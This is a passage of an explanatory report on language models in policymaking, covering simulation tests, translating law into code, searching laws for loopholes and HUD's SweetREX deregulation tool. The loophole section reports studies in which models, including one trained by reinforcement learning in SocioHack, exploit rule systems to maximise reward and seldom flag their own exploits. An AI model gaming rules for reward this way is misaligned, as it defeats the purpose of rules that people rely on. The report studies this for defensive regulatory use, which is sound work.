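The models did about as well as someone who assumed that no treatment would work. The last row shows a risk in designing such tests, because these trials were too small to distinguish a model that understood the treatments from one that had learned nothing about them.

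### Testing against a past reform

*LLM Economist* checks its simulated workers' incomes against US data, but it doesn't test whether the workers respond to a tax change as Americans do. A better test would compare the simulation's prediction of the effect of a real tax reform with the effect economists measured.

As with the congestion charge, the test case must not be in the model's training data. GPT-4o predicted an effect of 4.2 points for the Swedish payment, which was closer to the published estimate for the whole trial than to the 4.7 points measured in the part used for testing. Batistoni and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data to check whether it included the published estimate. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that their simulated twins strongly showed the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whichever option is already selected, in a classic experiment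 but not in a newly designed one.

*HouseholdBench* comes closer to the right test, because it includes household spending after the US tax rebates of 2001 and the stimulus payments of 2008. On its questions about policies and economic shocks, the best model's error was about 14% lower than that of a forecast of no change. But economists published estimates of both effects years ago, so the models may have seen them in training. The benchmark also scores predictions of each household's spending rather than of the payment's effect. For example, one household that received a $300 rebate spent $4,046 in one quarter and $4,643 in the next. A model could predict the second figure well from the household's past budget and still be quite wrong about how much of the increase the rebate caused.

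A fairer test would use a reform that economists evaluated after the model's training ended, by comparing people the reform affected with people it didn't. Before seeing the evaluation, the researchers would record the model's predictions, including how much each income group's working hours and earnings would change. They would then compare the model's error with that of simple forecasts, such as no change or the average response to earlier reforms. They would need several reforms, ideally large ones with precisely measured effects, because one good prediction could be luck.

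Good evaluations of tax reforms take years, and by then the newest models may have been trained on them. Researchers could test an older model whose training data is public, but a pass would be little evidence about newer models. Passing would also justify confidence only in simulations of reforms of a similar kind and size. The planner in *LLM Economist* can change every rate by 20 percentage points in a year, far more than most reforms that could serve as tests. It also picks the schedule that scores highest, so it tends to favour those whose benefits the simulation overestimates.

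Giving the model more information about past behaviour helps it predict responses to familiar rules. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict which of China's flexible workers would enrol in a pension. The model improved mostly because they added clues to the prompt, including provincial pension rules and effects estimated with a standard statistical method, and removed errors from its training examples. But the Lucas critique also applies to those estimated effects.

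*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests using language models to choose which treatments to test on people. In its simulations of three foreign-policy experiments, the models got the direction of the effects right but could misjudge their size. Choosing treatments this way could save a government money on trials of tax reminders or simpler forms. It is less useful for setting tax rates, because economists already expect higher rates to discourage some work, and the best rate depends on how much work they discourage.

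## Turning rules into code that can be tested

Predicting how people will respond to a new tax is hard. Working out what one household owes under it can also be hard, because the conditions, definitions and exceptions may be scattered over many pages. Formalisation means translating a legal text into code or logic that a computer can run. Anyone can then enter a household's details and see the result, and other programs can search the code for gaps, contradictions or avoidance schemes.

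Governments call this "rules as code". According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began the practice in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales turned its Community Gaming Regulation into code and used that code to build a compliance tool. People used to write nearly all of this kind of code by hand. Language models can now write much of it, so the main difficulty is checking whether the code is right.

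### A rule of two sentences

Consider an invented benefit:

> A household receives €100 a month for each child under 16 if its income is below €30,000 a year. The income limit does not apply to one-child households on the islands.

A programmer first identifies who must do what, and under which conditions. Here an agency must pay a household, depending on its income, its children and where it lives. She then defines the terms that the text takes for granted, such as whether income means income before or after tax. Next she writes the general rule and attaches the exception to it:

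```
income limit applies: yes
    exception: no, if the household is on the islands
               and has one child

monthly payment:
    €100 × number of children under 16,
        if income is below €30,000 or the limit does not apply
    otherwise €0
```

Finally, a lawyer works out by hand what some sample households should get, and the programmer runs the code on them.

| Household | Income | Ages of children | Correct payment |
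|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland | €25,000 | 4 and 9 | €200 |
| Mainland | €30,000 | 4 | €0 |
| Islands | €50,000 | 4 | €100 |
| Islands | €50,000 | 4 and 9 | €0 |
| Islands | €50,000 | 10 and 17 | €100 or €0 |

The last household has one child young enough for the benefit and another who is too old. If "one child" means one child under 16, the exception applies and the household gets €100. If it means one child of any age, the household gets nothing. The programmer has to choose a reading, because the program must produce a number. If she counts all the children, she has chosen the second reading, possibly without noticing the choice.

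### Catala

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) worked with lawyers to design Catala, the best-documented language for this work. Statutes usually give a general rule first and its exceptions later, sometimes many paragraphs later. Catala lets programmers keep that order and label each exception as they reach it. If two rules apply to the same case and neither is an exception to the other, the program stops with an error, which means either the programmer made a mistake or the law contradicts itself.

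In French agencies, lawyers write a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers code from it, often without looking at the statute. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed staff at one large administration and learned that programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what the specification meant. With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together and write the code for each paragraph directly below its text. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home.

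Sellers qualify for that exemption only if they owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. Catala had no built-in unit for a year at the time, so the programmers had to find out how many days legally count as a year. A separate regulation sets a year at 365 days for this purpose, so two years is 730 days.

Another paragraph of Section 121 gives a surviving spouse up to two years after the death to sell with an exemption of $500,000 instead of $250,000. If the death was on 29 February 2004, it isn't obvious when the two years end. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, found that a standard Java date library gives 28 February 2006, while a common command-line tool gives 1 March. The programmer's choice of tool could therefore determine whether a widow who sold on 1 March can exempt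 up to $500,000 of her profit or only $250,000. Monat and colleagues wrote a program that detects such ambiguities, and found several in the code for France's housing benefits.

Merigoux and colleagues also coded France's family benefits, and their results matched the government's online simulator in every test they could compare. They discovered only by reading the simulator's source code that it left out the exemption from the income cap for one-child families in overseas territories. Their tests had missed the error, presumably because none involved such a family with an income above the cap.

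A conflict in the French housing benefit rules emerged in a similar way, when Merigoux rebuilt the program that the benefits agency uses to calculate payments. *Experience report* (2023) describes the project. One rule covered people who share a flat and another covered people who rent a single bedroom, and both could apply to someone who shared a bedroom with flatmates. The authorities replied that the case was unlikely and didn't say which rule should apply.

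*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) automates the search for such conflicts. The tool runs the program on one household and records which conditions it met. It then calculates the details of a household that would take a different path through the program, runs that one, and repeats. In just over six and a half hours, it generated 186,390 test cases for the housing benefits and found the bedroom conflict but no other errors. It also found all 20 faults that the researchers had planted in a restricted version of the program, in about half a second each on average. However, the tool only looks for cases in which the program has two answers or none, so it would miss an error such as paying €90 where the law requires €100.

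Lawyers might spot that kind of mistake by reading the code, but this is difficult. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students some Catala code with a deliberately reversed comparison, so that "at most" became "at least". After a short introduction and a chance to ask questions, seven students said they could certify the code, and only two of those seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging for people with no programming experience. The result also suggests that a lawyer's approval of a program shouldn't count for much without tests.

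### When a language model writes the code

Models had little Catala to learn from, so at first they wrote it very badly. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, gave models 89 provisions of French law and definitions of the terms they would need. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote grammatically valid code for 2.2% of the provisions with no examples and 88.8% with 16. The best of the smaller models the researchers trained on Catala reached 93.3%.

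Valid code can still be wrong. In one output that Lorenzo and colleagues examined, the model had dropped an exception beginning "except in the case of". In others it had invented the dates on which a provision started or ended. The researchers measured how closely the code resembled a human version but didn't run it, so they couldn't say how often it would pay people the wrong amount. *Know Your Limits* (2026) gives a better idea of how often valid code produces wrong answers. When Anthropic's Claude translated legal problems for a logic solver, none of its code was invalid, but 25.5% of the resulting answers were wrong.

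*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes loud errors from silent ones. A loud error stops the program from running, as when a model calls a function that doesn't exist. A silent error lets the program run and produce a plausible but wrong answer. In a test of a model from January 2024, code for a rule about a satellite and the International Space Station ran without an error message but ignored altitude when measuring distance. If one object was 400 kilometres directly above the other, the code would calculate the distance between them as zero.

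Newer models do much better, at least on tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines, with a separate function for each box on a form. They ran the program on sample returns, and where the results differed from the right answers, the model repaired it by one of two methods, either revising the program freely or rewriting only the functions for the boxes that were wrong. They then tested the program on returns that accountants had prepared separately. The table shows the share of 2025 returns on which every box was right.

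| Model | First draft | Free revision | Box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

When GPT-6 filled in the returns without writing a program, it got at most 66% right, even with web search, so writing code helped a great deal. Repair usually helped too, but on 2024 returns, free revision lowered GPT-6's score from 100% to 86.3%.

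A perfect score doesn't show that the program is correct. The sample returns used for repair exercised only 44% of its branches (the alternative paths it can take), and the accountants' returns exercised about 73%. Han and colleagues therefore picked 50 boxes at random and tried to prove that Opus 5.5's code would always give the same result as a human-written version. They succeeded for 43. The model had made a mistake in six of the other boxes, and the human had made one in the seventh, giving some widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions said $200,000. This is a far stronger check than running examples, but it requires a second version of the program to compare with, which a new regulation doesn't have.

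Tax forms are among the easiest legal texts to code, because the tax authority has already interpreted the statute and turned it into instructions for ordinary people, but benefit rules are harder. Georgetown University's Beeck Center tried commercial models on the rules for US food aid and Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports mixed results from chatbots, which often gave wrong information in a confident tone, and concludes that people must review what the models produce.

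### Model as Author

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe a way to organise this review, which they call "Model as Author". Their example is the policy "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt", and the process has five steps:

1. A language model receives the sentence and a list of the terms it may use, and drafts a rule.
2. A checking program rejects the draft if it contains a syntax error or draws any conclusion other than that a claim needs a receipt.
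3. The checker runs the draft in a copy of the system, on cases that the model hasn't seen. It reports wrong answers and regressions, which are cases that came out right before the change and no longer do.
4. If the draft fails, the model gets the checker's message and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
5. A person adopts, edits or refuses a draft that has passed.

In all five trials, the model ended with a rule that passed all six hidden cases, three times at the first attempt and twice after one repair. When the checker's error message explained what to change, the model fixed the fault at the first request in all 10 runs, compared with 5 of 10 when the message was only "expected ';'".

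These checks catch misspelt terms, broken syntax, forbidden conclusions and any mistake that changes the answer to a test case. They miss errors in a well-formed rule if no test case exposes them. For example, if the model wrote "500 francs or more" instead of "above 500 francs", the draft would pass unless one of the test cases was a claim for exactly 500 francs.

One sentence about receipts needs only a few test cases, but a rule base with 20 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million combinations. Software such as CUTECat can generate the households to test, but a lawyer still has to work out what each household should receive. Goutagny and colleagues make this easier by choosing round sums of money where possible. At five minutes each, a lawyer would still need about 15,500 hours to work through their 186,390 cases.

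Having another model review the rules doesn't solve the problem. Handschuh and colleagues planted structural faults in sets of rules, and ordinary checking programs found them all. With 64 rules, however, models succeeded in only two or three of ten attempts to find a rule that could never apply. That fault can be found from the rules alone, whereas finding an error of meaning also requires knowing the law's intent.

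Agencies could test a coded rule by comparing it with another program, but both may contain the same misreading of the rule. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) points out that researchers have usually tested coded law against official software, calculators or other coded versions. Records of how officials and courts decided real cases would be better evidence, though a new rule has no such records.

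### Splitting rules into obligations

FRTracker, the platform behind Leahey's monthly counts of US rules, uses a much simpler method that splits each rule into obligations. Each obligation has an actor, a duty word such as "must" or "may not", and an action. The benefit rule above would yield one obligation, that the agency must pay the household.

Nobody could calculate a payment from that because it omits the income limit and the exception. But FRTracker can process almost any regulation this way, even a vague one, because it doesn't have to determine what the words mean. It extracted 2,556 obligations from the documents published in October 2026, of which 1,191 were in proposed rules and so not yet binding.

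Readers can also use the obligations to compare a proposal with the final rule, or to see what took effect without a proposal. In September, Leahey counted 88 obligations in eight interim final rules. The counts can shift when FRTracker reprocesses a document, and a duty to put up a sign counts the same as a duty to rebuild a factory. Comparing counts can also miss an important change. If the final version of the benefit rule cut the income limit from €30,000 to €3,000, the agency would still have one obligation.

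### Rules that are vague on purpose

A vague word such as "reasonable" may let legislators agree when they can't agree on a number, and it leaves officials room to deal with cases that nobody foresaw. If a statute lets an agency waive a fee in cases of "undue hardship", and a programmer codes this as rent above 40% of income, the programmer has made policy. The 40% would look like a technical detail, and nobody would have voted on it or had a chance to comment.

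Merigoux and colleagues avoid much of this problem by limiting Catala to law that leaves little to human judgement, such as taxes, pensions and family benefits. For other law, the usual reply is that code can mark where judgement is needed. An official could decide whether there is undue hardship and enter the answer with reasons, and the fee program would store both and calculate the rest. Lorenzo and colleagues cite a program from 1986 for the British Nationality Act in which people already supplied the answers for vague terms. The rule language that Handschuh and colleagues use can also leave a missing fact as "unknown" instead of treating it as false, so the program can pass an open question to a person.

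Agencies will be tempted to have a language model answer these questions too. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) does this for part of Dutch insolvency law. People wrote the rules in Catala by hand, and a language model supplies the inputs, with explanations that draw on past court decisions. An official could review each answer, but the review might become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

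Marking the vague terms answers the objection well when everyone can see which terms are vague. It helps less with phrases that look precise, such as "one child" or "2 years", because a programmer may not realise they need marking. Coding a rule while it is still a draft would help, since writing the code tends to reveal such ambiguities. Goutagny and colleagues suggest using their tool on planned amendments, when the legislature can still say what it meant.

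## Searching laws for loopholes

If a law written as code gives two answers for the same case, a program can detect the conflict without any information about the law's purpose. With a loophole, the law gives one clear answer that defeats its purpose. Someone has to know that purpose to recognise the loophole, but a program can do most of the searching.

### One counterexample is enough

One valid example is enough to confirm a loophole, whereas judging a whole policy requires predicting how everyone will respond to it. A machine can propose thousands of candidate loopholes, and most can be worthless as long as someone can discard the bad ones with little effort. An expert often can, because each candidate is a definite series of steps, and she can check each step against the provision it relies on.

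Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, compares searching laws for loopholes to checking software for faults. Faulty device drivers used to crash Windows, so Microsoft began using a program called a model checker to find the faults before the drivers shipped. The analogy is weaker when a search finds nothing, because a model checker can sometimes cover every state a program could reach, but nobody can list everything people might do under a law.

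Suppose a rule has one loophole, and each attempt by a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding it. If the attempts were independent, a thousand of them would all fail about 37% of the time. But a model's attempts tend to resemble one another, so a thousand of them may amount to far fewer independent ones. If the loophole depends on something the model's attempts never include, more attempts won't help.

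### Simulated companies looking for low taxes

If the relevant law is written as code, a program can try many courses of action and find the profitable ones. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, did this for a multinational company that wants to use one patent in several countries. They translated about a dozen American, European and Bermudan laws and legal doctrines into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The program could simulate setting up a subsidiary, transferring the patent or licensing it from one company to another, as long as the coded law allowed the step.

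The researchers fixed the revenue in each country, from $700 million in the United States down to $30 million in Ireland. Every structure that traded in all four countries therefore had the same total revenue and should have made about the same profit after tax. When they sorted the structures by profit, the researchers found sharp drops between groups. Only the legal arrangements could explain these drops, so they suggested loopholes.

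They then counted which provisions each group relied on. The most profitable structures used two provisions of Dutch tax law an average of 2.9 times each, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. This pointed to part of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. A second program, which learned what the most profitable structures had in common, recovered the outline of the whole scheme, including the Irish part, which the counts were not enough to identify.

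About 83% of the structures that fitted the learned description were highly profitable, but the description seems to have missed about a third of all highly profitable structures. The paper reports a sensitivity of 99.4%, which would mean that the description missed almost none, but its figures are consistent with one another only if the labels for sensitivity and specificity were swapped.

This method is appealing because nobody has to tell the program what a loophole looks like. However, the researchers knew the scheme in advance and coded the laws that made it possible. To find an unknown scheme, they would have to code much more law. Fratrič and colleagues call this coding the main bottleneck, because even the larger language models they tried did not do it reliably enough. Newer models are much better at turning tax rules into code, but a translation mistake could still hide a real loophole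 or create one that the law doesn't contain.

### Giving language models the legal text

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, avoided the translation by giving models the original text of the law. They assembled 36 past strategies for reducing US taxes, 29 of them from a public list kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Public descriptions leave out details that a taxpayer would need, so a tax lawyer had to reconstruct the steps. Checking a tax loophole is easier than judging a tax system, but each strategy still took at least nine hours to build and verify.

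The researchers first asked models whether each strategy would achieve its goals. They also asked about a sabotaged version, with one step changed so that the strategy would fail. The table shows how many strategies the models judged "viable", meaning that the legal argument had at least a reasonable basis. A taxpayer who discloses a strategy that meets this standard may avoid penalties even if it later fails in court.

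| Model | Real strategies judged viable | Sabotaged strategies judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

A competent tax lawyer would have scored zero in the last column. The first three models did reject every sabotaged version under a stricter standard, which was whether the strategy was legally correct. But the researchers had kept revising the sabotaged steps until those models rejected them, so the perfect score is little evidence of the models' ability.

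In a second test, the models had to fill in one missing step of a strategy. The best model gave an answer equivalent to the original for only slightly more than half of the 144 steps.

In the third test, the models had to invent a whole strategy from the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal. Blair-Stanek and colleagues used two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an expert graded the 72 results. Eighteen of the strategies (a quarter) worked, eleven from o1-preview and seven from Claude.

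One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. Broadly, it gives the taxpayer most of a loss on an investment while other investors receive most of the matching gain. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found nothing that suggested it. They can't rule out that the model had seen a private tax-planning document, but they consider this unlikely because advisers guard such documents closely.

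One new strategy in 72 attempts would be an excellent yield if checking took no effort, but the models were poor at checking. When the three stronger models graded a sample of the invented strategies, their grades correlated with the expert's at between 0.30 and 0.48. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave the lowest grade and was more generous than the expert on half of the strategies.

The earlier results give a rough idea of how much a model could help as a filter. Suppose a model invents 100 strategies, of which 25 work, and o3 makes mistakes at the same rates as in the table. o3 would pass about 24 of the working strategies and 25 of the 75 broken ones. The expert would read about 49 strategies instead of 100, and about half of those would not work.

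These models date from 2024 and 2025, and there are signs that newer ones find more. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers who used language models to find what they call a substantial number of flaws in German law. As far as they know, nobody had recorded these flaws before. They also say that courts stop most exploits by interpreting the law, so attempts to use some of these flaws might fail in court.

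### Training a model to score well under old rules

The tax researchers asked their models for tax strategies. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, wanted to know whether a model would find loopholes if it was only trying to get a good result. They built 72 simulated rule systems, called SocioHack, and trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B, in each by reinforcement learning. One round of training works like this:

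1. The model reads the rules, its role (such as an airline passenger), and how many points each outcome earns. Nothing in the instructions mentions loopholes.
2. It writes six plans in ordinary language.
3. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matches each plan to a hidden list of possible actions. It then works out the consequences from a hidden description of the system, and adds up the points.
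4. The researchers' program turns the points into rewards and adjusts the first model to make highly rewarded plans more likely.
5. Gemini writes a new rule, or patch, against each successful exploit. Plans in later rounds have to obey all the patches so far.

A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing. For any other plan,

reward = e + q

where q runs from 0 to 1 according to the plan's rank among the six, and e is 1 if the plan beats the best earlier score and 0.5 if it doesn't. The model therefore always has a reason to look for something better than its last success. Ten rounds produce 60 plans.

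One test used 32 systems based on real rules, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents. In each case, institutions had found loopholes and amended the rules to close them. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. The model got credit for an amendment if one of its plans exploited the loophole that the amendment had closed.

Another 20 systems contain loopholes that the researchers planted. The last 20 retell those systems in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, where knowledge of real institutions should be less useful. The table shows the share of the answer key that each method recovered with the same number of plans.

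| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| 60 separate attempts, no training | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with patches, no training | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and varying the best plans, no training | 53% | 52% | 59% |

After training, a small model recovered 61% of the amendments without being asked to look for loopholes, and 91% of the plans it found through training matched at least one amendment. But the untrained model recovered 54% in 60 separate attempts, so training explains only a modest part of the result. In the invented worlds, training did worse than separate attempts. The real loopholes are also well documented, so the model's pretraining data may have included descriptions of them.

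The scoring is also somewhat generous. Gemini was used to judge whether a plan matched an amendment, and one plan for buying airline tickets matched nine amendments out of ten. People who checked 100 of these judgments agreed with 93, but the mistakes included plans that got credit for doing exactly what the amendment required.

About 13% of the distinct plans under real rules matched no amendment, and Liu and colleagues count these as novel. The lack of a match is a reason to have a lawyer review them, but it doesn't show that they would work, since a bad plan would also match no amendment.

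With heavier penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes. The researchers had multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20.

### Patching the rules and searching again

For five of the real rule systems, Liu and colleagues continued the training for 100 rounds. Under the drug-patent rules, the model found 64 distinct loopholes and the rules accumulated 58 patches. Under the rules that cap basketball teams' salaries, it found only 12. Scores usually peaked early and then fell, while new loopholes kept appearing. Many of the later loopholes reused an earlier mechanism, reworded to comply with the patches, because a patch often banned the form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

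Liu and colleagues conclude that searching and patching don't converge on a stable set of rules. Their figures can also be read more hopefully, since in four of the five systems every plan in the final round failed. But each round has only six plans, and a rule with dozens of patches may block honest plans along with exploits. The study doesn't measure how much legitimate activity the patches still allow, which a legislature would want to know.

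The drug-patent run also suggests that a search can anticipate reform. The model's first patches followed the order of real changes in 2003 and 2013, and later ones resembled bills that Congress was still considering in 2026. This is a single case, and the model could have read about the bills.

### A subsidy for electric vans

An invented rule shows how the cycle might go in a ministry:

> A business with fewer than 10 employees receives €4,000 for each electric van it buys.

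Suppose a ministry wants more small businesses to use electric vans, so it pays €4,000 for each one bought by a firm with fewer than 10 employees. A model told to collect as much subsidy as possible proposes that two plumbers sell the same van back and forth. An official checks the plan against the text and finds that both firms are small enough and each sale counts as a purchase. After ten sales, the government would have paid €40,000 and there would still be only one van. A lawyer adds that a court might treat the sales as a sham, but the ministry would rather fix the rule than rely on winning.

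It drafts an amendment that no business may claim twice for the same van. The model then proposes passing the van around 20 businesses, which costs the government €80,000. The amendment bans the pattern in the first plan, but the government still pays for vans already on the road. A better version pays once per van, when the van is first registered, which stops both plans.

Before adopting the new wording, the official tries it on ordinary cases. A florist who buys a new van still gets the money, but a florist who buys a used one from a large company no longer does. The ministry has to decide whether that is acceptable, and no search can answer this because it depends on what the subsidy is for.

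In the next search, a delivery company with 45 employees splits into five companies of nine. The ministry responds by counting the employees of all companies with the same owner. The model then makes another thousand attempts and finds no more loopholes.

The rule still has a loophole. A business can register a new van, collect €4,000 and sell the van abroad a week later, making a profit if it loses less than €4,000 on the sale. The model could not have found this plan because the simulation had no foreign buyers. Requiring businesses to keep a van for two years would prevent this, but would also penalise a business whose van is wrecked in a crash. The ministry could write an exception for such cases, but the exception would also need to be searched for loopholes.

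### Regulators and avoiders use the same tool

A tax adviser could run the same search and keep the results private. According to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, Shapiro considers this dual use inevitable, because a system that can work out what the law requires can also work out how to get around it. Developers can't rely on models to refuse. Liu and colleagues' model often refused when told outright to hack a system, but almost never refused when asked to maximise a score. When asked to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative.

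The researchers disagree about how open such work should be. Fratrič and colleagues want public bodies or outside groups to test every new law and publish the results, leaving human policymakers to choose the amendment. The team also hopes to make tax planning available to people who can't afford advisers. That would be fairer, but it could be expensive for governments. A 2026 essay on loopholes in AI regulation, *can we rely on law*, points out that many areas of law work only because hiring lawyers to avoid the rules costs too much.

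Blair-Stanek and colleagues are more guarded. They shared all 36 strategies with IRS researchers but published only five, including the apparently new one in full. Other researchers must sign an agreement to see the rest. Liu and colleagues withheld detailed plans that people could use against existing rules, and note that the historical loopholes they studied were already public and patched. They argue that avoiding the subject would leave the method to "less-cautious actors" and deprive defenders of what they need to respond. This argument is reasonable, especially since they used a small model that anyone can download, so withholding the plans denies people a ready-made list but can't stop them from running their own search.

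Regulators have the advantage of seeing a rule first. If they find a loophole in an unpublished draft, they can fix it by rewriting the draft, whereas closing one after enactment may require a new statute or another full rulemaking. Once a US agency publishes a proposal for comment, people who want to avoid the rule can search it too, and they have good reason to keep quiet about what they find until the rule is final. An agency would therefore do best to search before it publishes the proposal and again before it issues the final text.

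Even then, those trying to avoid the rule may have a better model by the time it takes effect. *can we rely on law* imagines a bill drafted with the best model of 2027. Three months later, newer models find countless loopholes in it. The essay suggests giving regulators exclusive access to the strongest models, which would help if regulators used them. But it expects public bodies to adopt AI more slowly than private firms, which can plan in secret and may need to succeed only once.

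The damage a loophole does also depends on how fast the government can close it. When US officials extended export controls to companies at least 50% owned by a listed firm, firms responded with shell companies that were 49.9% owned. Officials then told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes a more dangerous kind of flaw, which Sadler and Sherburn call a legal zero-day. Such a flaw is previously unknown, does serious harm before a court can act, and takes a long time to fix. Searching a law before enactment is most useful for finding flaws like these, because an amendment would come too late.

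Legislatures can also write rules that depend less on exact wording. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets courts cancel the tax savings from a transaction designed to avoid tax. Such a rule can cover schemes that nobody listed in advance. The simulations in SocioHack had no court that could apply one. In the van example, the ministry could refuse to pay for any arrangement whose main purpose is to collect the subsidy. Honest businesses would be less sure of what they are allowed to do, and officials would have to judge doubtful claims one at a time. Officials could handle a few dozen a year, but probably not the thousands that cheap legal advice from a model might produce.

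## Reviewing existing rules for repeal: US housing regulations and San Francisco's city code

Governments have used language models to read existing rules and pick out candidates for repeal. In 2025 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tried a tool that recommended which HUD regulations to delete. San Francisco used a different tool to list the passages in its city code that require officials to write a report, and left people to decide which reports to drop.

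### How SweetREX worked

HUD's tool, SweetREX, came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut spending and regulation, and which Elon Musk led at first. It takes its name from a DOGE associate, Christopher Sweet, and DOGE's slides call it an "AI solution for regulation extermination". According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, the advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained the slides and the instructions for reviewers through freedom-of-information requests. The released file, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describes a process with five steps:

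1. The program takes one section of a regulation and fetches the text of the statutes that the regulation cites as its authority.
2. A language model, working from more than 8,000 words of instructions, judges whether a statute requires the section and compares it with nine criteria. It then recommends keeping the section, deleting it or deleting part of it.
3. The recommendations go into a spreadsheet with one row per section. Policy staff agree, disagree or exclude the section from the exercise, and lawyers review their choices.
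4. The program turns the finished spreadsheet into a marked-up regulation and a draft notice of the repeal, which lawyers edit and send to the White House for review.
5. After the public has commented, the program groups the comments by argument. Staff choose which arguments to include, and the program drafts the final rule.

Four of the nine criteria concern legal authority, such as whether the section goes beyond the "best reading" of its statute. Three concern burdens on the economy, small businesses and private parties generally. The last two cover sections that merely repeat a statute and sections that classify people by race.

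In *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, Thubron summarises what the Washington Post learned from documents and officials in July 2025. The tool had reviewed 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks. DOGE wanted every agency to use it to list rules for elimination by 1 September. DOGE then planned to combine the lists and eliminate about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal rules by January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. It predicted savings of $1.5 trillion a year. A White House spokesman said that the work was at an early stage and that the administration had approved no single plan.

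### A hundred thousand comments in an afternoon

DOGE told HUD that the tool would save 93% of the time staff spend on deregulation. According to FedScoop, one of the estimates behind this figure was that analysing more than 100,000 public comments would take 2.4 hours instead of about 36. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions were "wildly incorrect". The official said that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to finish quickly.

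The 2.4 hours is probably DOGE's total for all the steps, since cutting 36 hours to 2.4 is a 93% saving. For the comments alone, the released slide lists 0.2 hours with the tool and 10 hours without it. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* also puts the time with the tool at less than half an hour.

These smaller figures make the estimate even harder to believe. Without the tool, a lawyer would have to get through nearly three comments a second to finish 100,000 in 10 hours. The slide also gives 10 hours each for drafting the proposal and the final rule, which suggests that nobody had timed any of this. With the tool, the lawyer would have 12 minutes for all the comments, or less than a hundredth of a second each. That might be long enough to read a summary, but not to check it against the comments.

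### When deletion is the default

A HUD employee said that the tool made several errors. In several places, its output said that a regulation's drafters had misunderstood the law, when the tool's own interpretation was wrong. HUD and DOGE have published no error rate, so it is impossible to tell how common these errors were. Lawyers could have roughly estimated the rate in a few days by checking a random sample of 50 recommendations.

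DOGE relied on HUD's staff to catch such errors, but made this harder by telling them to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case". Reviewers who agreed to delete a section did not have to explain further, while those who wanted to keep it had to write three or four sentences, ideally showing that it was "essential" to the department's mission, its legal obligations or the integrity of a programme. They needed only one sentence to justify deleting a section that the model had not proposed eliminating.

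Defaults matter most when reviewers are short of time. In a hypothetical example, a tool marks 500 sections for deletion and is wrong about 100 of them. The staff have time to study only 200, and they judge all of those correctly. If the other 300 contain the same share of mistakes, deleting them by default would repeal 60 sections that the department should have kept, while keeping them by default would leave in place 240 that it could have repealed.

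Those 240 sections may take up a lot of people's time and money, so deleting them by default isn't absurd. Old rules accumulate partly because nobody has much reason to remove them, and legislatures sometimes address this by making a law expire unless they renew it. But wrongly repealing a section is harder to correct than wrongly keeping one, because a department can delete an obsolete section next year, while restoring a repealed one normally takes a new rulemaking.

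### Leading the model

The instructions to a model can also favour one answer. All nine of DOGE's criteria describe reasons to remove a section, and none describes a reason to keep it. A list like this produces false alarms even if the model applies each criterion carefully. If a perfectly good section has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each test, the errors are independent, and one failure is enough to mark it, the chance that it fails at least one of nine tests is

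1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

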